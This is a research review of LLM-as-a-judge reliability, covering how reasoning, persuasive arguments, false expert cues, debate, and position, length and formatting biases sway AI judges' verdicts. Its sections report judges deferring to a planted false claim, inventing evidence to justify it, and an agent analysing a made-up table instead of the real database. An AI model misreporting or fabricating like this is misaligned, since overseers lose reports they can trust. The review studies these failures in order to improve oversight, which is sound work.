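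| Judge | Original reasoning | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end | False sentences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy drive judges' decisions. The evidence for fluency is stronger. Adding irrelevant true sentences at the start cut acceptance by about 30 points for three of the five judges, whereas making those sentences false had a smaller and less consistent effect. GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers with the false sentences than with the true ones. "Fluency" is a loose label, because the inserted sentences read smoothly but disrupt the coherence of the argument.

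The paper interprets the drop as a sign that all judges can detect sufficiently obvious problems in a trace. But the inserted sentences did not affect whether the answer was correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1.0% of the answers with true sentences at the start, so it must have rejected about 98% of the correct ones. It was rejecting answers because of flaws in the surrounding text, which is the opposite of accepting a wrong answer because its argument reads well.

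### From the answer's reasoning to the judge's own

These experiments vary the length of what the judge reads. The judges wrote no reasoning of their own, so the losses are not overthinking, but they become relevant to overthinking if a judge that works through an answer step by step ends up adopting the answer's argument.

Tu and colleagues had models judge their own answers immediately after producing them. Qwen3-14B accepted 71.5% of its own answers to Natural Questions. When it acted as a separate judge of its own answers, it accepted 70.9% with the reasoning shown and 60.2% without, so having just written the reasoning had about the same effect as reading it.

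Of the judges Laddha and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-3B was the one whose performance on maths fell the most when it reasoned. Their error analysis shows that most of its additional errors were on answers with partly correct steps and a wrong final result. The judge followed the plausible steps and accepted the result, even though its prompt contained the correct answer. They call this "reasoning sycophancy".

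The study gives no counts, however, so it is unclear how much of the loss this explains. Judges can also tend to accept wrong answers without long reasoning. When the three best judges in the study gave one-word verdicts, 60% to 65% of their errors were false acceptances.

### Taking over the proposer's rule

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined judges that do write out their checks. A stronger model (the proposer) tried to solve a problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

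The judge saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence, or a debate in which a second strong model, the critic, also said whether it agreed and why. The table shows the two judges' errors on ARC as percentages of all cases.

| Judge | Material shown | False acceptances | False rejections | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Solution only | 13.3 | 10.8 | 24.2 |
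| Gemini 3 Flash | With defence | 18.3 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | With defence and critic | 8.3 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Solution only | 16.0 | 21.0 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | With defence | 27.7 | 2.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | With defence and critic | 18.5 | 0.8 | 19.3 |

The proposer's defence made both judges accept more wrong solutions, but it prevented even more false rejections, so they made fewer errors overall. An argument can therefore help a judge recognize a correct answer that it could not have worked out itself. The strong judges that read raw reasoning traces did not become more likely to accept solutions. One likely reason for the difference is that a proposer writes a defence to persuade, whereas a trace also records the model's doubts.

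Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' responses and label what went wrong. In 89% to 100% of the false acceptances on ARC, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and confirmed that the solution followed it, but didn't properly check the rule against the puzzle. In one case, the proposer described the output as four copies of the input, some of them flipped, and the judge checked the rows and found that they matched this description. But the solution had 165 wrong cells. The judge could have discovered that the rule was wrong by applying it to the puzzle's examples, one of which contradicts it.

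Elasky and colleagues describe false rejections as the result of the judge doing the wrong work, rather than too little work as in false acceptances. In between 67% and 100% of false rejections, the judge built a faulty case against a correct answer, for instance by deriving a slightly wrong rule and rejecting the solution for breaking it. In one programming case, the judge claimed that the code would overwrite the last item of a list when an index was −1, but the line just before rules out that value. The judge also traced an example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

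If that is right, longer reasoning could help or hurt. Judges that use the extra time to test the proposer's rule on the puzzle's examples should accept fewer wrong answers, but judges that use it to look for possible faults may reject more correct ones. A single AI reviewer assigned the labels and no human checked them, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages. The contrast also varies by task. On programming problems, the two weakest judges usually accepted wrong solutions by repeating the proposer's claims as if they had checked them.

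### When debate helps and when it doesn't

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of strong and weak models. Adding a critic reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 points in three of them, including both pairings tested on ARC, and made no clear difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims.

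In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the reviewer found that 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts involved real checking without a critic, but only 16% to 31% did with one. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing in any pairing, so most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

Debate between judges of similar strength lowered accuracy in the study by Laddha and colleagues. Three judges gave separate verdicts on an answer. If they disagreed, they criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. In all seven panels that used the full thinking budget, debate was less accurate than the panel's best judge working alone.

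The largest gap was 3.3 points, for a panel of Qwen3-4B and two weaker models. Some of that loss could come from giving weaker judges two of the three votes. Panels of three copies of the same model avoid this problem, and they lost between 0.7 and 2.6 points. Two of the copies sampled their output with added randomness, which may also have lowered accuracy.

Laddha and colleagues found that in 35% to 40% of the cases where three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first, a copy with the right verdict gave it up after reading the others' arguments. They do not report how often copies switched from a wrong verdict to the right one, but the panel's lower accuracy suggests that these corrections did not make up for the right verdicts that were lost. They suspect that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the judges little of substance to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread easily.

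### False cues given to judges with tools

A judge that can run code or query a database doesn't have to rely on an argument. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges rely on the evidence they gather. Four judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed tasks such as migrating a database or fixing a software bug. The judges could read the full record of the agent's work and inspect the result.

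Each judge assessed each case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence to the prompt falsely claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion, and had the judge assess the case three more times. This cue reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reversed 18% across all five sets of tasks. Chance probably accounts for some of these reversals, since the majority of three runs can change on a close case even without the cue.

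A panel of three models compared the judge's work with and without the cue and assigned each harmful flip (a right verdict that the cue made wrong) to one of three causes:

- Over-trust: the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the cue. In one case, it confirmed that the agent had migrated all 200 customer records, but failed the work with the words "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence".
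- Hallucination: the judge invented evidence or a requirement to justify the cue. One task asked for three distinct text-editing macros, and the judge marked the agent down because two of them were trivial, which the task allowed.
- Under-investigation: the judge stopped at the first sign that supported the cue. One agent analysed a 12-row table that it had made up, not the real database of about 300,000 employees. Without a cue, the judge found this out in 30 tool calls. When told that the work was complete, it stopped after 11 and gave a score of 95% instead of 25%.

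Over-trust caused 67% of the harmful flips for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7. The two open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly across the three causes. In an over-trust flip, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it, much as in a harmful reversal during reasoning. But an outside claim with no supporting argument prompts the flip, so these results don't show that judges abandon right conclusions as often without such a claim.

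The two Claude judges flipped more often in cases they investigated for longer, while the open-weight judges flipped less often in such cases. These correlations are weak, between 0.12 and 0.27 in size, and may not be causal. As with long reasoning traces, unclear cases may both take longer to investigate and be easier to flip.

### Whether solving the problem first would help

If a judge solved the problem before reading the answer, the answer's argument could not influence its result. This might keep the judge from adopting a wrong rule from the answer. But having the right result is not always enough. Qwen2.5-3B had the correct answer in its prompt and still followed the student's steps, and the Claude judges often deferred to a false cue after reaching the right conclusion themselves. It would probably be safer to have the judge solve the problem in a separate run and have a program compare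 its final answer with the one being judged.

Solving the problem first only helps if the judge can solve it. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the ARC puzzles by itself, while the proposer solved 62.5%. If the judge accepted only solutions that matched its own, it would wrongly reject at least 50% of all solutions. When it examined the proposer's solutions directly, it wrongly rejected 10.8%. Solving first would help least on problems that are easier to check than to solve, which is where judges are most useful.

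Elasky and colleagues tested a related instruction, which was to check independently. With their original prompt, they told the judge to do its own trace of the code on an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased and find a specific failing input before rejecting a program. The judge sometimes invented failing inputs for correct programs, so they ran it again with a simpler prompt. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions and has a maximum of 1.

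The simpler prompt raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B from 0.66 to 0.75 when it saw only the solution, and from 0.69 to 0.77 when it also saw the defence. It made little difference for the larger Qwen3.5-122B. For gpt-oss-20B it lowered the solution-only score from 0.79 to 0.72, perhaps partly because this judge produced more unreadable verdicts without the detailed instructions. The simpler prompt left out several instructions at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of independent checking. They do show that telling a judge to check for itself can make its verdicts worse if it checks badly.

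Brown and colleagues tried a checklist that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 work out the task's requirements itself and cite evidence for each one. It reduced the rate of harmful flips only from 18% to 16%. A one-line instruction not to defer to any earlier review, because it might be unreliable, cut the rate to 5%. But the instruction also made the judge ignore correct cues more often, so the share of its wrong verdicts that those cues corrected fell from 30% to 12%.

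## Position, length and related biases in reasoning judges

A judge's verdict can also depend on details unrelated to an answer's quality, such as its position or length. A 2025 study reported that reasoning judges favour the later of two answers and suggested that training them to reason was the cause. But the study also found a larger effect in a related model that doesn't produce long reasoning. In the most direct comparison, which switched reasoning on and off in one small model, reasoning made verdicts more consistent under every bias tested. No study appears to have measured how a judge's position or length bias changes as its reasoning gets longer.

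### How bias tests work

To test a judge for bias, experimenters change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether the verdict changes. For position bias, they swap the order of the two answers. For length bias, they pad one answer with words that add nothing. In other tests, they add a cue, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer answer B.

Many studies report consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the two answers swap places. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the right verdict, but a judge can score badly because it is erratic as well as because it is biased. A judge that chose at random would pick the same position in both orders half the time without preferring either. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when judges had to choose between two summaries, they picked the same position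 in both orders in 24% of cases (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). The higher figure could come from position bias, difficulty telling the summaries apart, or both.

Comparing a judge's accuracy between the two answer orders is more informative. If a judge is right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first and 70% when it comes second, it favours the first position, since random errors would lower both figures about equally.

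### DeepSeek-R1's preference for later answers

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared three ordinary models with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B retrained to reason like R1. The models were asked to pick the better answer in each pair, and human raters had marked one answer as better. The table shows their percentage accuracy on one set of pairs, Emerton-DPO.

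| Judge | Reasoning model | Better answer first | Better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 60 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 39 | 93 |
| R1-70B | Yes | 61 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 90 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | No | 84 | 70 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn from texts in which deliberation comes before the answer. Such a model might therefore treat the first of two answers as a step in an argument and the second as its conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and verdicts shifted towards the second answer, an effect they call "superficial reflection bias".

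However, DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning comparison model, had a gap of 54 points between the two positions, compared with 25 for R1. V3's gap was also larger on the other three sets of preference pairs, and it reacted similarly to the inserted phrase. Long reasoning is therefore not necessary for either effect. Something the DeepSeek models share, such as their training data, is a more likely cause, and Wang and colleagues suggest this for V3.

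An effect of reasoning is more plausible in the Llama models. The original favoured first answers, while the retrained version slightly favoured later ones. But the retraining could have passed on other tendencies of R1 along with its reasoning, so this comparison can't show whether the reasoning caused the change.

Small gaps in this study mean little because V3's accuracy on Emerton-DPO ranged from 54% to 70% across the paper's four bias tests even before the researchers changed the order or added a cue. That variation could account for a five-point gap, but not for the 54-point gap.

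The order of the options hardly affected R1 on ten-option factual questions. In chemistry, it scored 92% when the correct option came first and 91% when it came last. V3 scored 57% and 37%, so on these questions it favoured the first option, the reverse of its preference on Emerton-DPO. A model probably relies less on position when it can work out the answer.

### Claims about majority opinion

When Wang and colleagues added a false claim that most people preferred the worse answer, R1's accuracy on Emerton-DPO fell from 73% to 37%. V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, fell further, from 70% to 25%, although the paper describes reasoning models as tending to be more vulnerable to this cue. Across both model families and all four sets of preference pairs, the reasoning model lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning counterpart in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-4o, which does not produce a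 long reasoning trace, lost the least on every set, between 4 and 11 points.

Wang and colleagues also read some of the reasoning traces. In the traces they describe, the judge starts with its own assessment, mentions the majority's supposed view, and gradually adjusts its criteria until it agrees with that view. This reversal would be harmful if the first assessment was right. But V3, which wrote no such trace, followed the cue more often, so the reasoning may only reveal the cue's influence, not cause it.

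### Reasoning switched on and off in one model

Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B in both thinking and non-thinking modes on 1,000 cases from RewardBench, which avoided the problem of comparing different models. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same after each change.

| Change to the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
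| Lengthen the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Attribute an answer to a named model or an expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Attribute an answer to a member of a demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 |

A few results for individual categories were the opposite. In Chat Hard, for example, naming an answer's source changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning on, lowering consistency from 85.7% to 83.7%.

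Part of the improvement follows from the judge's higher accuracy. If a judge changes its verdict when the answers swap order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the share of inconsistent pairs can't be more than twice the error rate. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B got about 96% of maths and coding verdicts right, so its verdicts had to agree across orders for at least about 92% of pairs. They agreed for 96.4%, up from 76.4% with reasoning off.

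The gain in Chat Hard is better evidence of reduced position bias. Accuracy there was 79% with reasoning on, so consistency could have been as low as 58%, but it rose from 72.8% to 80.0%. The verdicts are more stable either way, but this doesn't show whether reasoning made the judge less sensitive to position or just left it with fewer close calls.

### Position bias in newer judges

Newer reasoning judges don't share R1's preference for later answers. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to choose the sounder of two plans for a machine-learning experiment. One plan came from a published paper, and the other was a nearly identical copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound plan in about 66% of single comparisons, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a judge was right in only one order, the sound plan had often come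 first, which suggests a preference for first answers.

In 92% of the cases that Opus 4.6 judged correctly in only one order, its reasoning in that order correctly explained what was wrong with the tampered plan. But a judge could describe the same feature as a "red flag" in one order and as a good solution in the other. Ebadian and colleagues conclude that models often recognize a relevant problem but give it too little weight.

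The judges' sensitivity to order varied widely. Opus 4.6 judged 47% of the 1,858 pairs correctly in only one of the two orders, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had judged correctly in both orders.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that position bias is now negligible. None of the five judges tested favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. But the two answers in that test were identical and the judges could declare a tie, so the result may not apply to answers that differ.

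### Length, style and imitated reflection

Soumik measured length bias by expanding 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length without adding facts, so the judges should have called each pair a tie. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
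| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's preference for shorter answers is based on a net difference of six pairs, so its size is uncertain, but the contrast with Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro is large. When Soumik instead made answers incomplete by cutting them to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. They could recognize when extra length was useful, though three also rewarded padding.

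Formatting had a larger effect than length for most judges. Four of the five strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 such pairs, these judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

Imitated reflection is one of the twelve bias categories in JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took pairs of answers with human preference labels and either made the worse answer more attractive in some irrelevant way or added a misleading cue. Their main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that the changes made wrong.

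The table shows this share for five judges, in percent. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the net loss of accuracy in points, allowing for wrong verdicts that became right.

| Judge | Length | Majority claim | Imitated reflection | All twelve biases | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 19.5 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
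| o4-mini | 30.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 22.6 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2 | 31.0 | 33.7 | 26.9 | 10.4 |

The paper credits strong reasoning with making the first three judges more robust. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, did about as well as o4-mini on the main measure, and its net loss was less than half that of R1 or o4-mini. The models also vary in size and training, so the results can't show whether reasoning itself helps or hurts. Nor do they suggest that reasoning judges are especially susceptible to imitated reflection. The small non-reasoning Qwen2.5-7B was by far the most affected of the five.

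JudgeBiasBench would not detect the position bias found in R1. Its position test starts with the better answer first, moves it to second place, and counts correct verdicts that become wrong. A judge that favours later answers would do better after the move.

### Remedies and panels of judges

Soumik compared nine methods of reducing bias, including one that requires step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The step-by-step method reduced the preference for formatting from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's accuracy on the adversarial benchmark LLMBar from 74% to 87%. None of the nine methods reliably reduced length bias across all the judges.

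Another common remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This helped Gemini 2.5 Flash on ordinary chatbot answers but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73% to 62%, because ties replaced some verdicts that had been right. With this method, 32.8% of Claude's results on the chatbot answers were ties. When Soumik also asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores against a rubric, that share fell to 12.5%. Soumik attributes the drop to more consistent verdicts across the two orders, further evidence that some reasoning can reduce sensitivity to position.

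Scoring each answer separately eliminates order effects, but it can reduce accuracy. In the experiment-plan study by Ebadian and colleagues, every judge was 4 to 19 points less accurate with separate scores than with single pairwise comparisons. Opus 4.6, which had the strongest position bias, lost the least accuracy.

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a second judge as a critic and encouraged it to disagree with the first. After one round of debate, verdicts were less consistent for all nine pairings and all four biases they tested. When the answers were swapped, DeepSeek-V3's verdicts on one benchmark stayed the same 82.1% of the time before the debate and 71.5% after it. Further rounds made little difference.

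Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying bias. But a critic that pushes for a different verdict may just make the outcome more random, which would lower consistency even if no bias grew stronger. Testing this would require repeating debates with unchanged prompts, or checking whether verdicts moved towards the longer answer or a particular position.

One of the four biases in the study, "chain-of-thought bias", may also not really be a bias. It means that a verdict changes when the judge works through the task itself before assessing the answers. In the tests without debate, this happened in 12% to 21% of cases, depending on the judge and benchmark. The measure counts helpful changes as bias, along with harmful ones.

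Panels did better when the judges worked separately and another model, a meta-judge, read their verdicts and made the final decision. Overall consistency was typically within 2% of a single judge's. When GPT-4o-mini was the meta-judge and was asked to draw its own conclusion from four judges' verdicts, consistency across orders rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on one benchmark. Debate was also less of a problem when the critic was a model modified to have no position bias. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more consistent than it had been on its own.

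### Whether longer reasoning makes bias worse

The experiment-plan study by Ebadian and colleagues comes closest to testing this for judges. They ran several models on the same 1,000 pairs at different levels of reasoning effort. In every model, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose with effort, though the gains were smaller at the higher levels.

This measure combines accuracy with consistency, so it can improve even if the bias stays the same. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when the better answer comes first and 60% when it comes second, and that every pair it gets right in the second case it also gets right in the first. It is then right in both orders for 60% of pairs. If more reasoning raises the two figures to 85% and 75%, it is right in both orders for 75% of pairs, but the position gap is still 10 points.

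The order of the answers can affect how long a judge reasons, so comparing long traces with short ones wouldn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, the Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5 tended to write longer traces when the sound plan came second. *Value Leakage* (2026), which tests whether models' values influence their numerical estimates, has a similar problem. Most models showed less bias when they reasoned for longer, but a first estimate on the "bad" side of a threshold led to both longer reasoning and lower bias, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra reasoning helped.

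Experiments on tasks other than judging give mixed results. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to multiple-choice questions reduced position bias in almost all models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models chose between economic options. Step-by-step reasoning made position bias much stronger in three of them and reversed its direction in the fourth. The results may differ because reasoning can find the right answer to a factual question, but a choice that depends on preferences may not have a right answer.

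Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested models for bias using a design that would also suit AI judges. The models made management decisions in 30 scenarios, each with and without a feature meant to trigger a bias, such as an irrelevant number. The reasoning models did this at several thinking budgets, and Kraishan recorded how many tokens they actually used.

The budgets often failed to control how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three, and DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lowest limit. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more, within the range of reasoning it produced. An instruction to restate every number before answering reduced the influence of the irrelevant number in all five scenarios that tested it, but the effect was small and not statistically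 significant.

An equivalent study of judges would run the same pairs in both orders at several thinking budgets. At each budget *b*, let *F*(*b*) be the judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first and *S*(*b*) its accuracy when it comes second. The position bias is then:

*G*(*b*) = *F*(*b*) − *S*(*b*)

Longer reasoning makes the bias worse if *G*(*b*) moves further from zero as the judge reasons more. For length bias, the experimenter would compare the judge's accuracy when the better answer is padded with its accuracy when the worse answer is padded. The study would also have to record the tokens used and repeat unchanged prompts to measure chance variation. It should include pairs of equal quality, because a judge that gets nearly all the unequal pairs right has little room to show a bias on them.

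## Task difficulty and judge confidence as predictors

Reasoning leaves most of a judge's verdicts unchanged, so it would help to know in advance which correct ones it will make wrong. The evidence that judges overthink easy cases and benefit from reasoning on hard ones is weaker than it looks, partly because studies use "difficulty" to mean different properties of a case. A judge's confidence in its initial verdict better predicts whether that verdict will change. But low confidence is not a reason to skip reasoning, because reasoning changes low-confidence verdicts more often in both directions, from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

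### Easy and hard cases on RM-Bench

Wu and colleagues compared published reward models on RM-Bench and found that scalar models did better on easy cases and generative models on hard ones. The table shows percentage accuracy for two models of each type. The last two rows show the team's own 8-billion-parameter judge, which can give an instant verdict or reason first.

| Model | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard |
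|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Generative | 86.2 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | Generative | 92.0 | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Trained 8B judge | Instant verdict | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| Trained 8B judge | Reasoning first | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 |

RM-Bench's easy and hard labels refer to the style of the answers, so a model that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy cases and 0% on hard ones. Both scalar models in the table do worse than chance on the hard cases, so a bias towards elaborate answers probably explains part of their success on the easy ones.

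The published models also differ in size, base model and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The generative model BR-RM-Qwen-14B scored slightly higher on easy cases than any scalar model in the detailed results, so not every generative model does worse on them.

Turning reasoning on in a single judge gives the opposite pattern. The 8B judge gained 10.1 points on easy cases, 7.7 on normal ones and 5.9 on hard ones. The 4B version gained 7.8, 6.9 and 5.7. This comparison is the better test because the judge and the cases stay the same, and it shows no sign of overthinking on easy cases. However, "easy" is a poor label for this judge, since its verdicts without reasoning were slightly less accurate on those cases than on the hard ones.

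The judge's initial accuracy is a more direct measure of difficulty, but it doesn't by itself predict whether reasoning will help either. Without reasoning, the 4B judge got 75.8% of RM-Bench's chat cases and 73.1% of its maths cases right. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 0.8 points on chat and 14.1 points on maths. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, reasoning lowered the same judge's accuracy from 63.6% to 58.0%. It had plenty of room to improve on these questions, but a judge that doesn't know a fact usually can't work it out by reasoning.

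### Clear and close comparisons

A comparison can also be difficult because the two answers are almost equally good. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test called SAGE around this kind of difficulty in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* For each of 650 questions, they collected an easy set of six answers from models of very different strength and a hard set of six answers from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human annotators took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare a pair from the easy set and 10.4 minutes for one from the hard set.

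Thirteen judges compared every pair in both orders. They normally explained their judgment before the verdict, but in a second experiment they gave only the verdict. SAGE has no ground-truth labels. Its simplest measure is the percentage of pairs on which a judge contradicts itself when the answers swap places. The table shows this percentage for eight of the judges, and lower is better.

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
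|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

Without the explanation, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set, so judges seem to benefit from some reasoning even when the comparison is clear. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six more consistent. Feng and colleagues attribute this split to capability, with weaker judges needing the explanation and some of the strongest doing as well or better without it.

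The individual results fit that account only loosely. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard set, improved on both sets without the explanation. Qwen3-4B barely changed, while the larger Qwen3-30B got much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, so they may still have reasoned before their visible verdicts. If so, their stability is weak evidence of how judges perform without reasoning.

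A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Judges could declare a tie, and one that always did so would never contradict itself. Across the thirteen judges, inconsistency on SAGE correlated strongly with the error rate on labelled questions (rank correlation 0.89). But this comparison between judges doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 became more accurate when it became more consistent.

When Feng and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120b from low to high, its verdicts on close comparisons became somewhat more consistent. It was the only model they tested at several settings. They also had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. This suggests that judges often contradict themselves because their criteria change from pair to pair.

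### Hard problems and strong answering models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured a problem's difficulty by how often models solved it. Fifteen models, GPT-4o and 14 others with 2 to 72 billion parameters, gave 64 answers each to each of 4,444 questions in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The same models then judged answers one at a time, without a reference answer, writing out their reasoning before calling each answer correct or incorrect.

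The judges accepted more of the correct answers as the problems became easier, but their success at rejecting wrong answers had no clear relationship with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues explain the first result by the judge's tendency to solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the one it is judging. On a hard problem, its own solution is more likely to be wrong. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the judge's reasoning contained such a mistake.

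Reasoning could plausibly make a verdict worse in this way, mostly on hard problems. But every judge in the main experiment reasoned first, so the study cannot show how many of these answers the judges would have accepted without reasoning.

The judge trained by Wu and colleagues offers a partial check, because they counted how often its correct instant verdicts became wrong after reasoning. This happened to about 5% of correct verdicts on RM-Bench and to between 18% and 28% on JudgeBench, where the judge's initial accuracy was much lower. The JudgeBench figure is a range because the paper gives conflicting counts. So correct verdicts became wrong more often on the harder benchmark. The judge's accuracy still rose there, as the break-even rule allows when many initial verdicts are wrong.

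The strength of the answering model mattered more for wrong answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models can make one early mistake and then build a coherent solution on it.

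Wrong reference answers could exaggerate this contrast. If a strong model makes few real mistakes, mislabelled correct answers will be a larger share of its supposed errors, and a judge will be right to accept them. This seems unlikely to explain all of the fall from 68% to 17%, but it could explain some.

The result also limits what initial accuracy on a benchmark can predict. A judge may look reliable when grading weak models' answers but miss most of a strong model's errors, even on similar problems.

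### Judge capability

In tests of small models, stronger judges did not consistently gain less from reasoning, though one would expect them to because they make fewer mistakes without it. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 4B judge trained by Wu and colleagues gained 4.6 points from reasoning and the 8B judge gained 6.6. In the tests by Jayarao and colleagues, the gain was about the same at all three model sizes.

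More capable judges can also keep improving with more reasoning effort. In JudgeBench results that Wu and colleagues list for comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini improves from 69.4% at low effort to 89.8% at high effort on reasoning questions, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions.

A judge's ability to solve problems matters most on problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that judges' accuracy on these problems rose almost linearly with their ability to solve the problems themselves. On hard maths problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A better problem-solver may therefore be little better at judging the hardest problems.

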